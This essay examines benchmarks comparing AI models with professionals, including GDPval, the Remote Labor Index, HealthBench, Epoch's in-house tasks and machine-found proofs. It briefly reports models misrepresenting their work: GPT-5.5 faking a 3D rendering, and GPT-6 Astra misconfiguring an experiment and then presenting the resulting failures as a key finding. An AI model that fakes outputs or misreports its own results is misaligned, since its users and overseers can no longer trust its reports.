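Sonnet 4.6 is expected to beat its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, over 85% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change them. A score of 1633 therefore can't show that a model matches professionals unless their work is also in the ranking.

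### When the instructions are incomplete

GDPval's requests specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, which is more detail than most managers give. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* similarly criticizes the tasks for being self-contained, with no messy working environment for the model to navigate.

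The Remote Labor Index uses longer, less tidy work, drawn from paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the model's product with the one a professional delivered. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, July 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on GDPval.

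Both tests count a tie as a success, so the scoring method can't explain a gap of nearly 80 points. The kind of work probably explains much of it. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models or video and take people several days. They are also hard to judge. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a rendering faked by GPT-5.5, which an evaluator could catch only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

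### Doctors' answers and doctors' criteria

In medicine, OpenAI used written criteria instead of direct comparisons. For HealthBench, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. GPT-4.1 scores the replies, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI first used the criteria to compare its models with doctors, and some developers have since used them as training rewards.

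Doctors wrote some replies unaided and others by editing a model's reply. The unaided replies scored lowest. Editing raised the scores of replies by models from September 2024, but by April 2025 the models had improved so much that doctors' edits no longer raised the scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on the whole test, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

People who believe in pooled judgement would expect this. The criteria combine what many doctors think a reply should contain, and a single doctor writing one reply will forget some of it. A model trained to cover those points can outperform each doctor by the standards of doctors as a group.

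The comparison favors the model in some ways. Doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages, as OpenAI acknowledges. A checklist also rewards covering many points, so a doctor who gives only the most important advice can score below a model that gives the same advice along with six other reasonable suggestions. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own, and models often favor their own answers.

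A more basic criticism is that the criteria rest on doctors' opinions. No patient followed the advice, so nobody knows whether the higher-scoring replies would have led to better health. The criteria would also include any mistaken belief that most doctors share. HealthBench can therefore show that a model meets the profession's standards more fully than individual doctors do, but not that its medical judgement is better than the profession's.

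OpenAI has since introduced HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench with scores adjusted for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 63.4% for the model of that name and 60.9% for the best Claude model listed. It gives no doctor's score alongside them, so the figures only compare the models with each other.

### A workplace where no model met the standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

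A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but that two Claude models reached the level expected of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

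A model can meet most requirements and still fail every task. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 82% of the time would meet all ten in only about 14% of attempts. The requirements that models missed also tended to be the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In November, models working on research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they favored their own output over better work by people.

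The choice of tasks explains part of this result. Epoch removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for models. The test also covers only one small organization with high standards, and many professionals elsewhere might fail it.

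However, OpenAI's GDPval graders picked the better of two products, even if both needed more work, whereas Epoch's staff decided whether they would accept the product as it was. Epoch's staff also drew on preferences and habits that a model could at best infer from examples. The model did worst on these habits, which are close to the kind of knowledge that pretraining text barely covers. Mollick's more favorable but compatible assessment, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), is that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its remaining gaps no longer consist of simple errors.

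### Proofs that nobody had found

The results furthest from any average come from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the previous ones. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that by mid-November a group of physicists had affirmed the Lean version, while a 1,147-page written version remained unreleased.

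Language models contributed to other new results earlier in the year. An internal version of GPT-5.5 proved a long-standing conjecture about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some kind of order has to appear in it. OpenAI checked that proof in Lean too. GPT-6 Astra then helped improve a bound on the gaps between primes. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann reduced that to 240, and with Astra's help the figure is now 186. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

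These results contradict Askitas' argument that a model can't learn an idea nobody has yet expressed. Nobody had written these solutions down, so the models can't have reached them by giving the typical answer in their training text. Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so it isn't a strong objection that the models' proofs do too.

Results from models trained with proof checkers are much weaker evidence about feedback from experts, because a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on any specialist's opinion. A proof checker is also fast enough to check a million attempts. At an hour each, roughly the time a GDPval grader needs for one comparison, a lawyer would need 500 working years to grade a million legal memos, and might still reject the best one.

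### Why the results can't be traced to one stage

A released model is the product of pretraining, rewards from automatic checks, feedback from experts and the tools its developer gives it. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and mentions "targeted training for professional environments", but does not report how much each contributed. It disclosed even less about GPT-5.5, keeping the model's size, architecture and training methods private, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Its training data came from the public web, partners, users and human trainers, and the model learned through RL to reason before responding.

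OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company further trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to improve its GDPval results, and that the results improved. This suggests that developers can deliberately train models for professional work. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the improvement or the source of the reward, so the gain could have come from professionals' judgements, an automated grader or imitation of finished work.

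Some gains require no further training. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files and layout raised its win rate on GDPval by 5 percentage points, and letting it reason for longer raised the rate by as much as 6.1. Training also may not explain all of the improvement on the freelance projects, where the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. The later models also had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would.

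Even full disclosure of the recipe wouldn't be enough, because one stage can change what another is worth. Here are invented scores for four versions of the same base model:

| | Without expert feedback | With expert feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without automatic checks | 30% | 40% |
| With automatic checks | 45% | 75% |

Expert feedback adds 10 points by itself but 30 points to a model that has already learned from automatic checks. It therefore accounts for 22% of the total 45-point gain if it comes first and 67% if it comes second. The finished model's result of 75% is enough to show that it beats most professionals, but not to calculate either share.

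A developer could fill in such a table for a real model by training all four versions and having professionals grade them on GDPval. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, this would take 7,920 comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of a first review at $86, so the grading would cost about $680,000, and the training would probably cost far more.
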